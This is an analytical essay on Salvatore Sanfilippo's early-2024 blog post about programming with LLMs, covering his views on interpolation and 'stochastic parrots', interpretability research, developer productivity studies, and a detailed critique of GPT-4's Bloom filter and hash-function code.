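# Salvatore Sanfilippo's essay "LLMs and programming in the first days of 2024"

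## The essay, its author and his picture of language models

"LLMs and programming in the first days of 2024" is an essay by the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo about a year of writing software with large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and write code. Sanfilippo published the essay on his blog, antirez, which is also his online handle. Posts there show their age in days instead of a date. Simon Willison (2024) quoted two passages from the essay at 2:50 pm on 2 January in *January 2024*, a page of his programming weblog, so the essay went online that day or the day before.

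Sanfilippo, a Sicilian born in 1977, created Redis, a database that keeps its data in main memory so that other programs can read and write it very fast. He began it in 2009 and led the project until June 2020. Redis is written in C, the usual language for system programming, which is the writing of low-level software such as databases, where memory layout and speed matter. He later wrote on his blog, antirez, that he left to write a novel about AI and universal basic income. The novel, *Wohpe*, came out in Italy in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as he noted in a July 2026 post on the blog. He rejoined the Redis company in December 2024, almost a year after the essay.

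### The models and the translation

Most of the essay is about GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, which Sanfilippo used through the ChatGPT website. He pasted in code and questions and copied out the answers. The essay does not discuss coding agents, which edit files, run commands and test their own work with little supervision.

He also tried two local models, which people can download and run on their own computers. One of them, Mixtral, came from the French company Mistral. Willison explained its design a week later, when Mistral's paper appeared. Each layer of the network has eight blocks, and a router picks two of them for every token (a word or fragment of a word). The model therefore uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion weights (the numbers that a network adjusts during training) at a time.

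The other local model was deepseek-coder, a Chinese model for programming, which Sanfilippo said had 34 billion weights and ran on a MacBook with an M1 Max chip. It could fit in the laptop's memory only because of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 34 billion weights take up 68 gigabytes, more memory than any M1 Max laptop has. Storing them at 4 bits reduces this to 17 gigabytes but makes the weights less precise.

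Sanfilippo also used GPT-4 to translate the essay into English. A week after publishing it, he explained on antirez that he had written it in Italian, pasted it section by section into GPT-4, checked the English against the Italian, and corrected or rewrote where he had to. This took about as long as writing directly in English would have. He thought the result much better than his usual posts and was shocked to hear his own voice in it. Tools for detecting machine-written text rated it "100% by human". But he feared losing confidence in his English, and he feared that AI would make people too lazy to learn languages. He didn't use GPT-4 to translate the follow-up post, so that readers could compare the two. Close quotations from the essay are therefore largely in GPT-4's wording, though Sanfilippo read and approved it.

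### Interpolation

Sanfilippo begins his account of LLMs with a complaint about experts. He wrote that researchers found the designs of modern neural networks largely by trial and error and that the networks remain opaque, so he would have expected scientists to be cautious about what LLMs could not do. Many instead dismissed the models as somewhat advanced Markov chains, able only to repeat slight variations of their training text. Enthusiasts, meanwhile, credited them with supernatural powers.

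Sanfilippo took a position between the two camps by describing what language models do as "interpolation". In mathematics, to interpolate is to estimate a value that lies between known ones. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can estimate it fairly well for one o'clock, but much less well for next week. Sanfilippo used the word to mean combining patterns from the training data into a program that was not in that data. A model trained on many programs that read spreadsheets, and many others that average figures by month, can write one that does both for a new file.

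Sanfilippo thought that LLMs could at most interpolate, and that real models did even this only in part. They could blend ideas that appeared with some frequency in their training data, but they failed "disastrously" at tasks that needed subtle reasoning. He wrote that if the largest models could interpolate continuously across all the code they had seen, they could replace 99% of programmers, even though they would produce nothing truly new.

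Sanfilippo gave no count to support the 99% figure, which is best read as a remark about programmers. Near the end of the essay he wrote, with regret, that most programming now "consists of regurgitating the same things in slightly different forms". He doubted that this would be a good line of work in five or ten years. In his account, the jobs were at risk because the work was repetitive enough for a fairly modest machine to do.

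The term "interpolation" is less settled than it looks. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, 2021) uses the strict geometrical definition, under which a new example counts as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of the training examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, these averages fill the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By this definition every useful network extrapolates nearly all the time, because a new example with hundreds of dimensions almost always falls outside the equivalent region unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

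Sanfilippo plainly meant something looser. But he gave no measure of how far apart two programs are, and without one the ceiling is hard to test, because whenever a model writes something surprising, a defender can say that the space was wider than it seemed. People can observe how success falls off as tasks grow less familiar. Programmers on the forum Hacker News described their experiences of this in December 2025, under a later post of his, in a thread that frontpage copied. The user xiconfjs found that an LLM produced sound code whenever a solution already existed on a site like Stack Overflow, and otherwise invented functions and whole code repositories. Another user, barnabee, had seen models do well on tasks that were clearly not in the training data, but found that they struggled more when the type of task or approach was unfamiliar than when the exact task was. These are anecdotes,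 but barnabee's is close to what Sanfilippo meant by interpolating in part.

The ceiling also rested on the idea that a model learns only from human-written text. Sanfilippo dropped that idea in a later post on antirez, "Reflections on AI at the End of 2025". It describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. He thought a model could in theory keep improving for a very long time at a task such as making a given program faster. He wrote that LLMs had not yet had their "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, and asked whether one was really impossible. A model that learns from its own graded attempts has a source of patterns besides human code, so the way it is trained no longer implies that it can "at most, interpolate".

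### Knowledge without reasoning

The essay's best-known description of LLMs is "stupid savants who know a lot of things". Sanfilippo wrote that their knowledge was vast but their reasoning was rudimentary, often inaccurate and peppered with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

He drew a practical conclusion about who should lead. In pair programming, two programmers sit at one machine and decide together what to write. Sanfilippo dislikes the practice in general and thought an LLM would make a terrible partner, since the human would have to keep fighting off its nonsensical ideas. An "erudite fool" who only answers questions is another matter. The programmer keeps the initiative, and a bad answer costs little if he can recognise it. On an unfamiliar topic, the answers could lift a person from complete ignorance to the point of being able to go on alone.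 (By the summer of 2025 he was recommending on antirez that programmers design software together with a model, stupid suggestions included.)

If this account is right, LLMs should help most where a programmer lacks facts but can judge an answer, and least where the programmer already has the facts and needs help with reasoning. Sanfilippo's own year is consistent with this, since he used LLMs more and more for high-level code, especially in Python, and much less for C. The tasks that went well in the essay mostly called for knowledge he did not have or did not care to acquire, and the two that went badly were in C, where he is an expert. This does not prove the account, because he also suspected that sources on low-level programming might be scarce and often poor. In that case, some of what he took for weak reasoning in C was the models' lack of knowledge.

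Sanfilippo feared that LLMs would, at least at first, favour people who already had an advantage. He compared them to Wikipedia and YouTube video courses, which help people with the will, ability and discipline to use them but do little for people who have fallen behind.

Sanfilippo thought an LLM that knows a lot but reasons badly was still useful because programming had come to require much more knowledge. Twenty or thirty years earlier, he wrote, a programmer had to know a couple of languages, the classic algorithms and about ten fundamental libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The rest depended on intelligence, experience and design skill, which an LLM could not supply. Then languages, libraries and frameworks (larger skeletons into which programmers fit their own code) multiplied, often for no good reason in his opinion. Each has its own interface, a set of names and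 conventions that other programs must follow to use it. Programmers can't work these out by reasoning, so they have to remember them or look them up, and Google, which they used for this, had turned into what he called a sea of spam.

LLMs helped Sanfilippo switch from Keras to PyTorch, two libraries for building neural networks. He had worked with Keras for at least a year and already understood the networks he wanted to build. He did not feel like studying another manual, so he relied on LLMs to show him how to write the same networks in PyTorch.

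On this argument, the value of the models depends on a complexity that Sanfilippo thinks the industry should never have created. He still held that view in February 2025, when he criticised complex build systems and absurd chains of dependencies in "We are destroying software", a post on his blog, antirez. In the essay he did not consider whether models that make the complexity easier to handle might also remove the pressure to reduce it.

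### The argument against the parrot

The image of language models as parrots, which Sanfilippo attacked, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper warned against building ever larger language models, and much of it concerns the energy that training consumes and the prejudices in huge, unexamined collections of web text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in a passage arguing that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities learned from its training data, "without any reference to meaning", and that human readers supply the meaning because they cannot help assuming an intention behind fluent text. The paper was about models of the GPT-3 generation, well before ChatGPT.

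At the end of his essay, Sanfilippo considered a version of this worry, that LLMs may only seem to reason because the words give the impression of a meaning that is not there. He rejected the idea. Anyone who has worked with LLMs long enough, he held, knows that they blend what they have seen in ways that go well beyond random repetition. He argued that training them mostly to predict the next token must have forced them to form some abstract model, "weak, patchy, and imperfect", because they could not otherwise behave as they do. Since the theory was unsettled and the greatest experts disagreed, he thought it wise to believe what one sees with one's own eyes.

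Part of this inference is sound, and a little arithmetic shows which part. A simple Markov chain is a table that records, for each short run of words, how often each possible next word came after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and runs of five, the table needs 50,000⁵ rows, about 3 × 10²³. No collection of text contains more than a sliver of those runs, and the table has nothing to offer for the rest. LLMs give sensible predictions after long passages that have never occurred before, so they must be computing them from more general features of the text. (In a formal sense an LLM with a fixed limit on its input is a Markov chain too, since its next token depends only on the text within that limit. The label is then correct and tells us nothing about how the network arrives at its probabilities.)

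The step from "more than a table" to "an abstract model" is weaker. Training rewards only correct predictions, and a large set of separate rules of thumb might predict well without amounting to a model of the subject. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Personal impressions are also unreliable. In the 1960s, people who chatted with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that used simple pattern matching to turn their sentences back into questions, were ready to believe that it understood them. Sanfilippo had better grounds than they did, since he ran the code he got back and could see whether it worked. Still, he could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so his claim that it had "almost certainly" never seen one of his tasks was a reasonable guess.

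Researchers have to look inside a network to settle the question, and some had done so before the essay appeared. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

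Evidence from a commercial LLM came in 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside the network before the model began the second line, and the line then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the network passed through an internal step representing Texas. When they replaced Texas with California in that step, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

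These interventions are much stronger evidence than behaviour, because the researchers changed the inner state and the output changed accordingly. They do not show that such structure is everywhere. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

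Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) reported contrary evidence in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately, then trained it a little further to give the forces involved. The law of force they recovered from its answers was nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The network had learned to predict orbits accurately without finding Newton's law. "Must exist" was therefore too strong as a general principle, but "weak, patchy, and imperfect" describes the findings of 2025 rather well.

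### Whether anyone had retracted it

Early in the essay, Sanfilippo wrote that the notion of LLMs as stochastic parrots had been "almost universally retracted" in the face of the evidence. He named nobody who had retracted it, and he contradicted the claim in later posts. In his February 2025 antirez post "Reasoning models are just LLMs", he described critics who were only then "starting to shuffle the deck". In December 2025 he complained that certain AI researchers had kept calling LLMs stochastic parrots for years, and wrote that "almost everybody" had finally stopped in 2025.

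Even the later date is doubtful. Bender, who helped coin the phrase, kept up the attack in *The AI Con*, which she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published in May 2025. In the Hacker News thread on the December post, which frontpage preserves in an early state, the user jmfldn quoted the line about everybody having stopped and answered, "I haven't." Another reader, a_bonobo, remarked that he and Sanfilippo must move in very different circles, since LLMs still failed when he gave them a rare task. The user oersted replied that people also fail at tasks they lack the knowledge for, and that this does not make them unthinking imitators.

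The two sides were sometimes arguing about different claims. In December Sanfilippo summed up the parrot view as the belief that LLMs have no representation of what a prompt means and none of what they are about to say. The rabbit couplet is a direct counterexample to the second part of that belief. Bender and her co-authors, however, were writing about the link between words and the world or a speaker's intentions. A defender of their paper can accept that a network plans its rhymes and still deny that it means anything by them, but would find the paper's word "haphazardly" much harder to defend.

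Sanfilippo was also harsh on critics who did change their minds. Some of them said that chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had turned LLMs into a different kind of thing. "They are lying", he wrote, because the architecture is the same and the model still produces the steps one token at a time. He is right about the architecture, and he had made the same point in February about the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. But training had changed a good deal, and in the same December post he credited reinforcement learning with teaching models to arrange their tokens so that they converge on a useful reply. A critic who found the models of 2023 poor at reasoning and those of 2025 much better need not be lying. Sanfilippo himself had called LLMs' reasoning rudimentary in January 2024.

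Some readers thought Sanfilippo lacked the authority to make such claims. In the thread on frontpage, the user torlok dismissed the December post as a series of unsourced beliefs "by a random internet person". echelon replied that this person was "The creator of Redis". cinntaile objected that many of the claims were about AI research, in which Sanfilippo has no qualifications, but said his experience would carry weight if he kept to how useful the models are. matthewmacleod pointed out that a blog post is somebody writing down what they think, and that its author may be right or wrong and still have ideas worth reading.

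Cinntaile's distinction is a good one and also applies to the 2024 essay. Sanfilippo is an authority on whether C code is any good. He had some feel for how neural networks work from building small ones as experiments, but his claims about what goes on inside GPT-4 or what researchers had come to believe need outside evidence like anyone else's. The commenter feverzsj suspected a commercial motive and linked to the Redis company's page about AI, while danielfalbo doubted that Sanfilippo had any part in its business decisions. By December 2025 he was back at the company and had built it a data type for the kind of similarity search that many AI applications use, but when he wrote the 2024 essay, he had not run Redis for three and a half years.

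## Five tasks in which GPT-4 helped him

Sanfilippo supported his view of the models with five tasks that went well. Three required knowledge he lacked: how to get data into a neural network, how to talk to a Bluetooth device, and how to run an image detector that came with almost no documentation. For the other two, he had GPT-4 write the entire script, one for drawing graphs and one for summarising his rental income. He left out simple questions about which method of a class does what, because if LLMs could only answer those, he wrote on antirez, one might be tempted to agree with the sceptics.

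### Knowledge he could check

The smallest task came up in his work with PyTorch, which he had switched to from Keras. A neural network takes its input as tensors, grids of numbers with any number of dimensions, and needs those dimensions to be in a particular order. Sanfilippo had a function that fed his network batches of examples, but the batches were not in the shape the network needed. He showed GPT-4 the network and the batches and described how he wanted to represent the data, and GPT-4 wrote the code to reshape it. He then ran the code at the Python prompt to check whether the tensors had the right dimensions and the data was in the right order.

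He needed both checks because PyTorch doesn't report an error when data has the right shape but the wrong order. For example, a grid might have two rows, 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, each holding three successive readings from one sensor, while the network needs one row for each moment. Swapping the grid's rows and columns correctly gives 1 4, 2 5 and 3 6. Filling the new shape with the six numbers in their old order gives 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6, where each row mixes readings from two different moments. Both results have three rows of two, so PyTorch accepts either, and a network that gets the wrong one will train on scrambled data.

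The Bluetooth task was larger. Sanfilippo wanted a program that could communicate with devices built around the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, over Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power form of Bluetooth. He found the libraries meant to work on every operating system more or less unusable, so he decided to write for macOS alone, in Objective-C, using the system's own Bluetooth interface. He had last written a program in Objective-C ten years earlier and had forgotten the details of its memory management and its event loop, the part of a program that waits for events and runs the code that handles them. The Bluetooth interface was new to him, and he disliked its design.

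Sanfilippo pasted his failed attempts into ChatGPT, which explained what was wrong and how to fix it. He says the model wrote little of the final code but made writing it much faster. He called the program "not exactly beautiful", but it worked. Trying it on a real device very quickly exposes most mistakes in using the Bluetooth interface. This test is less likely to reveal a slow memory leak, which is a real risk for someone who has forgotten how a language manages memory, but a leak would matter little in a small tool for his own use.

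Sanfilippo had found a convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images) online and knew only that it detected certain features in a picture. He expected two outputs, "fine" and "has problems", but found hundreds. The file was in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, so he could extract the names of the inputs and outputs. He pasted these into ChatGPT along with the little he knew. ChatGPT proposed a layout for the input and suggested that some outputs were boxes marking possible defects, while others gave the likelihood of each defect. After a few minutes of back-and-forth, he had a Python script that converted an image into a suitable tensor and ran the network on it.

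The details became clear only when he ran the model on a test image and gave ChatGPT the raw numbers that came out. If the values for a box all lie between 0 and 1, they are probably fractions of the image's size rather than pixels. If a box has a horizontal position of 0.05 and a width of 0.3, the position probably marks the left edge, so the box runs from 0.05 to 0.35. If it marked the centre, the box would begin at −0.10, outside the picture. A few such boxes can settle the question, and drawing them over the test image would confirm the answer.

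Sanfilippo said he could have told dozens of stories like these. In all of them he needed to know something quickly, and it was something "*I can verify*" (his emphasis) in case the model's answer was nonsense. This works because testing an answer takes minutes, while finding one can take hours. But he could test the answers only because he already knew what a correct tensor or a plausible box looked like.

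### Time saved and work never attempted

Sanfilippo thought the most interesting thing about the Bluetooth client was that he would not have tried to write it without ChatGPT. He was sure he could have written it without help, but it was a side issue in a larger project, and the effort would have been out of proportion to the benefit.

This makes time saved an incomplete measure of what the model did for him. Suppose, with invented figures, that the client was worth ten hours of his time, and that writing it would have taken twenty hours alone and four with ChatGPT. Subtraction gives a saving of sixteen hours, but this overstates his gain, because he would never have spent twenty hours on the client. He got something worth ten hours for four hours of work, a gain of six. A study that covers only work programmers would have done anyway makes the opposite error, because it leaves this gain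 out entirely.

Side effects are also hard to count. For the client, Sanfilippo modified linenoise, his library for editing typed commands, so that a program can handle other events while the user is still typing. He considered this change much more useful than the client.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) presents a formal version of his argument. In its model, starting to use an unfamiliar programming language takes effort, and some projects become worthwhile only when an AI tool reduces that effort. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub over 28 months to see what changed when each began to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, compared with an average of 0.9 before. The number of languages new to the developer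 rose by 1.2, roughly four times the usual monthly figure. About two-thirds of the rise in languages remained when Quispe and Xu excluded all code that Claude had co-signed.

Quispe and Xu do not claim that Claude Code caused all this. Someone who has already decided to write an application in Rust may install an agent because Rust is unfamiliar. Sanfilippo tells us what he would have done otherwise, which is missing from their data, but his account covers one program and relies on his own judgement. He also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Quispe and Xu expect chat assistants to help mainly with languages that a developer already knows, and Sanfilippo only half remembered Objective-C.

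### Disposable programs

Sanfilippo let GPT-4 write all the code when he needed a more or less disposable program, one that met an immediate need and that nobody would maintain. His first example was a program that graphed a neural network's loss during training. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A training program usually records one loss for the examples the network learns from and another, the validation loss, for examples the programmer has held back. Sanfilippo's training program wrote both to a CSV file, a plain-text table.

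He showed GPT-4 the format and asked for a script that would plot both curves for one experiment, or only the validation curves if he named several files, so that he could compare experiments. This took thirty seconds, and he published the script as GPT-4 had generated it. Checking it was nearly as quick, because anyone who has trained a few networks can see whether the graph looks plausible and can compare a point or two with the table.

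The other script calculated the average rental price of Sanfilippo's apartments in each month from a CSV report of his Airbnb bookings, allowing for cleaning costs and the number of nights in each booking. He considered the program extremely useful but deadly boring to write. He pasted part of the file into GPT-4 and described the problem, and the script worked on the first try. He argued that GPT-4 had surely seen similar programs, but almost certainly not one that grouped data from this kind of file in this way, so he considered the result an example of interpolation.

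He published the full script on antirez. It keeps the rows that record reservations and calculates a nightly rate for each one by subtracting the cleaning fee from the amount and dividing the result by the number of nights. It then groups the reservations by apartment, year and month, and calculates the mean nightly rate for each group.

The last step gives each booking the same weight, however long it lasted, so short, expensive stays pull the average up. This is easy to miss. Suppose an apartment has two bookings in May, each with a cleaning fee of 30. One guest pays 130 for one night and the other pays 480 for nine nights. The script calculates nightly rates of 100 and 50 and reports an average of 75, but the owner earned 550 from ten nights after cleaning fees, which is 55 a night.

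The script also assigns each booking to the month it starts in. A five-night stay from 30 January counts entirely as January, although three of the nights fall in February. If no other booking starts in February, the script reports 0 for that month, because it replaces missing averages with zero. The owner cannot tell this 0 from that of a month when the apartment was empty. He also should not average the monthly figures over the year, since six months at 80 and six at 0 would give 40, which nobody paid.

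These choices may be exactly what Sanfilippo wanted. Averaging over bookings gives the rate in a typical booking, while averaging over nights gives what an occupied night earns, and his description of the task fits either. But a script that uses the wrong average for its user runs just as smoothly and prints an equally convincing table. To find out which average he has, the user must read the code or work out one month by hand, preferably a month with both a short and a long stay. This check matters even if the program is disposable, because the owner may keep using the numbers, for example to set next year's prices.

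### Who benefits

Sanfilippo feared that LLMs would at first help only people who already had an advantage. His own tasks suggest that he meant long experience in stating a problem precisely and recognising a bad answer. He had that experience but knew little about Apple's Bluetooth interface or the undocumented network. Experiments have mostly compared programmers by seniority or studied them on code they know well, so they provide only indirect evidence about his claim.

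One of them is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When they allowed AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

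The developers predicted that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Screen recordings showed that they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better, although the sample was too small to support strong conclusions from such comparisons.

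The trial had no beginners, so it cannot show whether experts benefit more or less than other people, but it does show that expertise alone did not guarantee a benefit. This contradicts the simplest reading of Sanfilippo's claim but fits his practice fairly well, since these developers already had most of the kinds of knowledge that he went to ChatGPT for. Becker and colleagues noted that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, which describes most of his five tasks.

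The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is a bigger problem for Sanfilippo, who wrote that he had learned precisely when to use LLMs and when they would only slow him down. The developers in the trial could also choose not to use the AI, and they misjudged its overall effect by almost 40 percentage points. Even an error that large could not mean the thirty-second script wasted his time, but it is a reason for caution about how much ChatGPT sped up his work on the Bluetooth client.

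The slowdown may already be out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, they took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, while the interval for the original slowdown, 2% to 39%, does not.

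METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, though the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. As with the Bluetooth client, comparing the same task with and without AI misses work that people will do only with it.

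In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues compared junior and senior developers directly. They combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested ways to complete code as they typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

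Only Microsoft supplied data on rank. Its junior developers completed 40% more pull requests with Copilot, and its senior developers 7% more. Juniors also gained more on two other measures of output, 21% against 16% on one and 29% against 13% on the other. This is the opposite of what Sanfilippo feared, but the evidence is weak. If juniors and seniors benefited equally, chance would produce a gap in pull requests at least this large about 13% of the time, and the other two gaps are even less conclusive. Demirer also told Dylan Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the economists never saw the code itself, so they could not judge its quality directly.

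Even a clear result would not have refuted Sanfilippo. A junior developer at Microsoft, a paid professional whose work is reviewed by colleagues, is hardly what he means by someone who has "fallen behind". Autocompletion also requires less of its users than a chat does, because they don't have to put a problem into words. The experiment is better evidence against the idea that only experts benefit than against his comparison with Wikipedia, which benefits people with will and discipline.

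A much larger observational study supports his view. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, used a neural network to detect AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, by 160,097 developers on GitHub. It estimated that output rose by 3.6% overall, with no significant benefit for developers early in their careers. According to a summary by Corvinus University, experienced developers produced 6.2% more commits, although they used AI for 27% of their code, compared with about 37% for newcomers. This pattern is close to what Sanfilippo predicted. However, people who take up AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their output, and more commits do not always mean more useful work.

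The studies disagree partly because some measure hours per task and others count pull requests or commits. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically used about five. Good results were more common in developers' own impressions than in objective measurements. Measures of advantage, such as job title or years on GitHub, are just as rough, because they show little about whether someone can tell a sound answer from nonsense, an ability Sanfilippo depended on in all five tasks.

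## Two C programming tasks in which GPT-4 failed

Sanfilippo wrote on antirez that when he programs in C, he almost always uses LLMs only as more convenient documentation. Any further help would require complex reasoning, which in his experience the models were almost never capable of. In one example, he asked GPT-4 to write a Bloom filter, a common data structure. In the other, he asked it to explain how llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, packs a model's weights into bytes.

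### The Bloom filter

A Bloom filter keeps track of which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. It consists of an array of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions. A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string, and the filter uses this number as a position in the array. To add a string, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a string, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. If any of them is 0, the string is definitely not in the set. If all of them are 1, the string is probably in the set, but it may be a false positive, meaning that it was never added and other strings set those bits.

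Sanfilippo asked GPT-4 for a small filter in good C that would hold 100,000 strings with at most 5% false positives, and told it to focus on the important aspects of the hashing.

*Building a Better Bloom Filter*, a paper by Kirsch and Mitzenmacher, gives the standard estimate of the error rate. After n strings have been added, any given bit is still 0 with probability about e^(−kn/m), so a new string is a false positive with probability about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. This rate is lowest when k = (m/n) ln 2, which leaves half the bits at 0 and makes the rate (1/2)^k. Setting that rate equal to the permitted rate p and solving for m gives m = −n ln p/(ln 2)².

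For 100,000 strings and a rate of 0.05, m is about 623,500 bits, or 78 kilobytes, and k is 4.32. Since k must be a whole number, the filter needs 4 hash functions. Rounding k down raises the rate to 5.03%, slightly above the limit, and about 1,200 extra bits would correct this.

GPT-4's program contains both formulas and calculates both numbers correctly. It uses the first to set the size of the array but never uses the second. It has only two hash functions, with a comment suggesting that the user add more "if needed". Two are too few for the 5% false positive rate Sanfilippo specified, since even two ideal functions would give a rate of (1 − e^(−2n/m))², or 7.5%. To reach 5% with two functions, the array would need about 790,000 bits.

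In the tasks that went well, Sanfilippo could usually check an answer by running it, but running this program shows almost nothing about whether it is correct. Its built-in test adds one string, looks up the same string and reports that it is probably in the set, as any Bloom filter would. To expose the fault, someone would have to add 100,000 strings, look up perhaps 10,000 others and notice about 750 false positives instead of 500, so an expert can find it faster by reading the code.

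The two functions are well-known general-purpose hash functions, though Sanfilippo complained that they were what one would expect from a badly written article on Bloom filters. *Hash Functions*, a web page at York University in Toronto, lists them as djb2 and sdbm. Djb2 starts from 5381, and for each character it multiplies the running total by 33 and adds the character's code. Sdbm starts from 0 and does much the same with 65599 instead of 33.

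GPT-4 also introduced an error into djb2 that Sanfilippo did not mention. The version on the York page uses unsigned integers, which wrap around to zero when they grow too large. GPT-4 used signed integers, which overflow on any string of four or more characters, and C does not define what happens then. Most compiled programs will still run, but this is not the good C that Sanfilippo had asked for.

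### Getting four hashes from one function

Sanfilippo then explicitly asked GPT-4 for a hash function that could produce any number of decorrelated outputs, meaning that knowing one output should not help predict the others. He found the new function "significantly more acceptable". It takes a string and an identifier i, so a filter can call it four times with i = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

He compared it with functions from two local models. Mixtral answered the same question as GPT-4. He gave deepseek-coder a faulty function identical to Mixtral's and asked it for a repair. All three functions are variants of djb2 and differ in how they use the identifier. The differences show up even in two-letter strings:

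| Model | How i enters the hash | Change in the hash of "ab" from i = 0 to i = 1 | Same change for "ba" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Added once, at the end | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Added at every character | 34 | 34 |
| deepseek-coder | Added to every character's code, which is then combined by XOR; combined by XOR again at the end | 159 | 31 |

Mixtral's function gives every string four neighbouring positions, which Sanfilippo called an extremely poor solution. In numbered file names, for example, raising the last character by one has the same effect as raising i by one, so the second hash of "file1" is the first hash of "file2". After someone adds "file1" and "file5", the filter will also report "file2", "file3" and "file4" as present.

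GPT-4's function avoids this failure but has a similar one. It adds i at every character, and each later step multiplies the earlier additions by 33. The hash of a string of L characters therefore changes by i(1 + 33 + 33² + … + 33^(L−1)), which is 34i for two characters and 1,123i for three, whatever the characters are. Adding 1 at every step has the same effect as moving every letter one place along the alphabet, so the second hash of "hal" is the first hash of "ibm". A filter that contains "hal" and "lep" will always report "ibm" as present.

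The flaw raises the false positive rate most when all the strings have the same length. Two such strings that share their first position share all four, so the last three functions don't help distinguish them. If the first positions are spread evenly over the array, the chance that a new string shares its first position with at least one of the 100,000 stored strings is 1 − e^(−n/m), or 14.8%. Several stored strings can also together set all four of a new string's positions, which brings the total false positive rate to about 24%.

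These figures hold for keys of five lower-case letters. In longer keys, the 32-bit total can wrap around between one value of i and the next, which removes some of the coincidences but not all. GPT-4's function also does better when keys vary in length, because each length has its own shift. With equal numbers of strings at each of ten lengths, the chance that a key shares all four positions with a stored string of the same length falls to about 1.6%. Varying the length doesn't help Mixtral's function, because it uses the same shift for every length.

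Sanfilippo's praise of GPT-4's correction was therefore generous. The correction is better than Mixtral's function, but for short keys of equal length it can make the filter worse than the one in the first program. The two functions in that program would give a false positive rate of about 7.5% if they were close to ideal.

GPT-4 had already written the parts it needed for a better solution. In *Less Hashing, Same Performance* (2006), Kirsch and Mitzenmacher proved that two independent hash functions, combined as h₁ + i·h₂, can generate any fixed number of positions without raising the false-positive rate of a large filter. GPT-4's first program contained two different hash functions, and its second used the form h₁ + i·h₂, but with an h₂ that depended only on the length of the string.

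In the simplest version of the method, each of the k positions falls in its own section of p bits, where p is prime. Two strings share all their positions only if both functions give them the same values, which happens in about one in p² pairs. With four sections in a filter of this size, a new string has about a four in a million chance of sharing all its positions with any one of the 100,000 stored strings, compared with 14.8% for a fixed shift.

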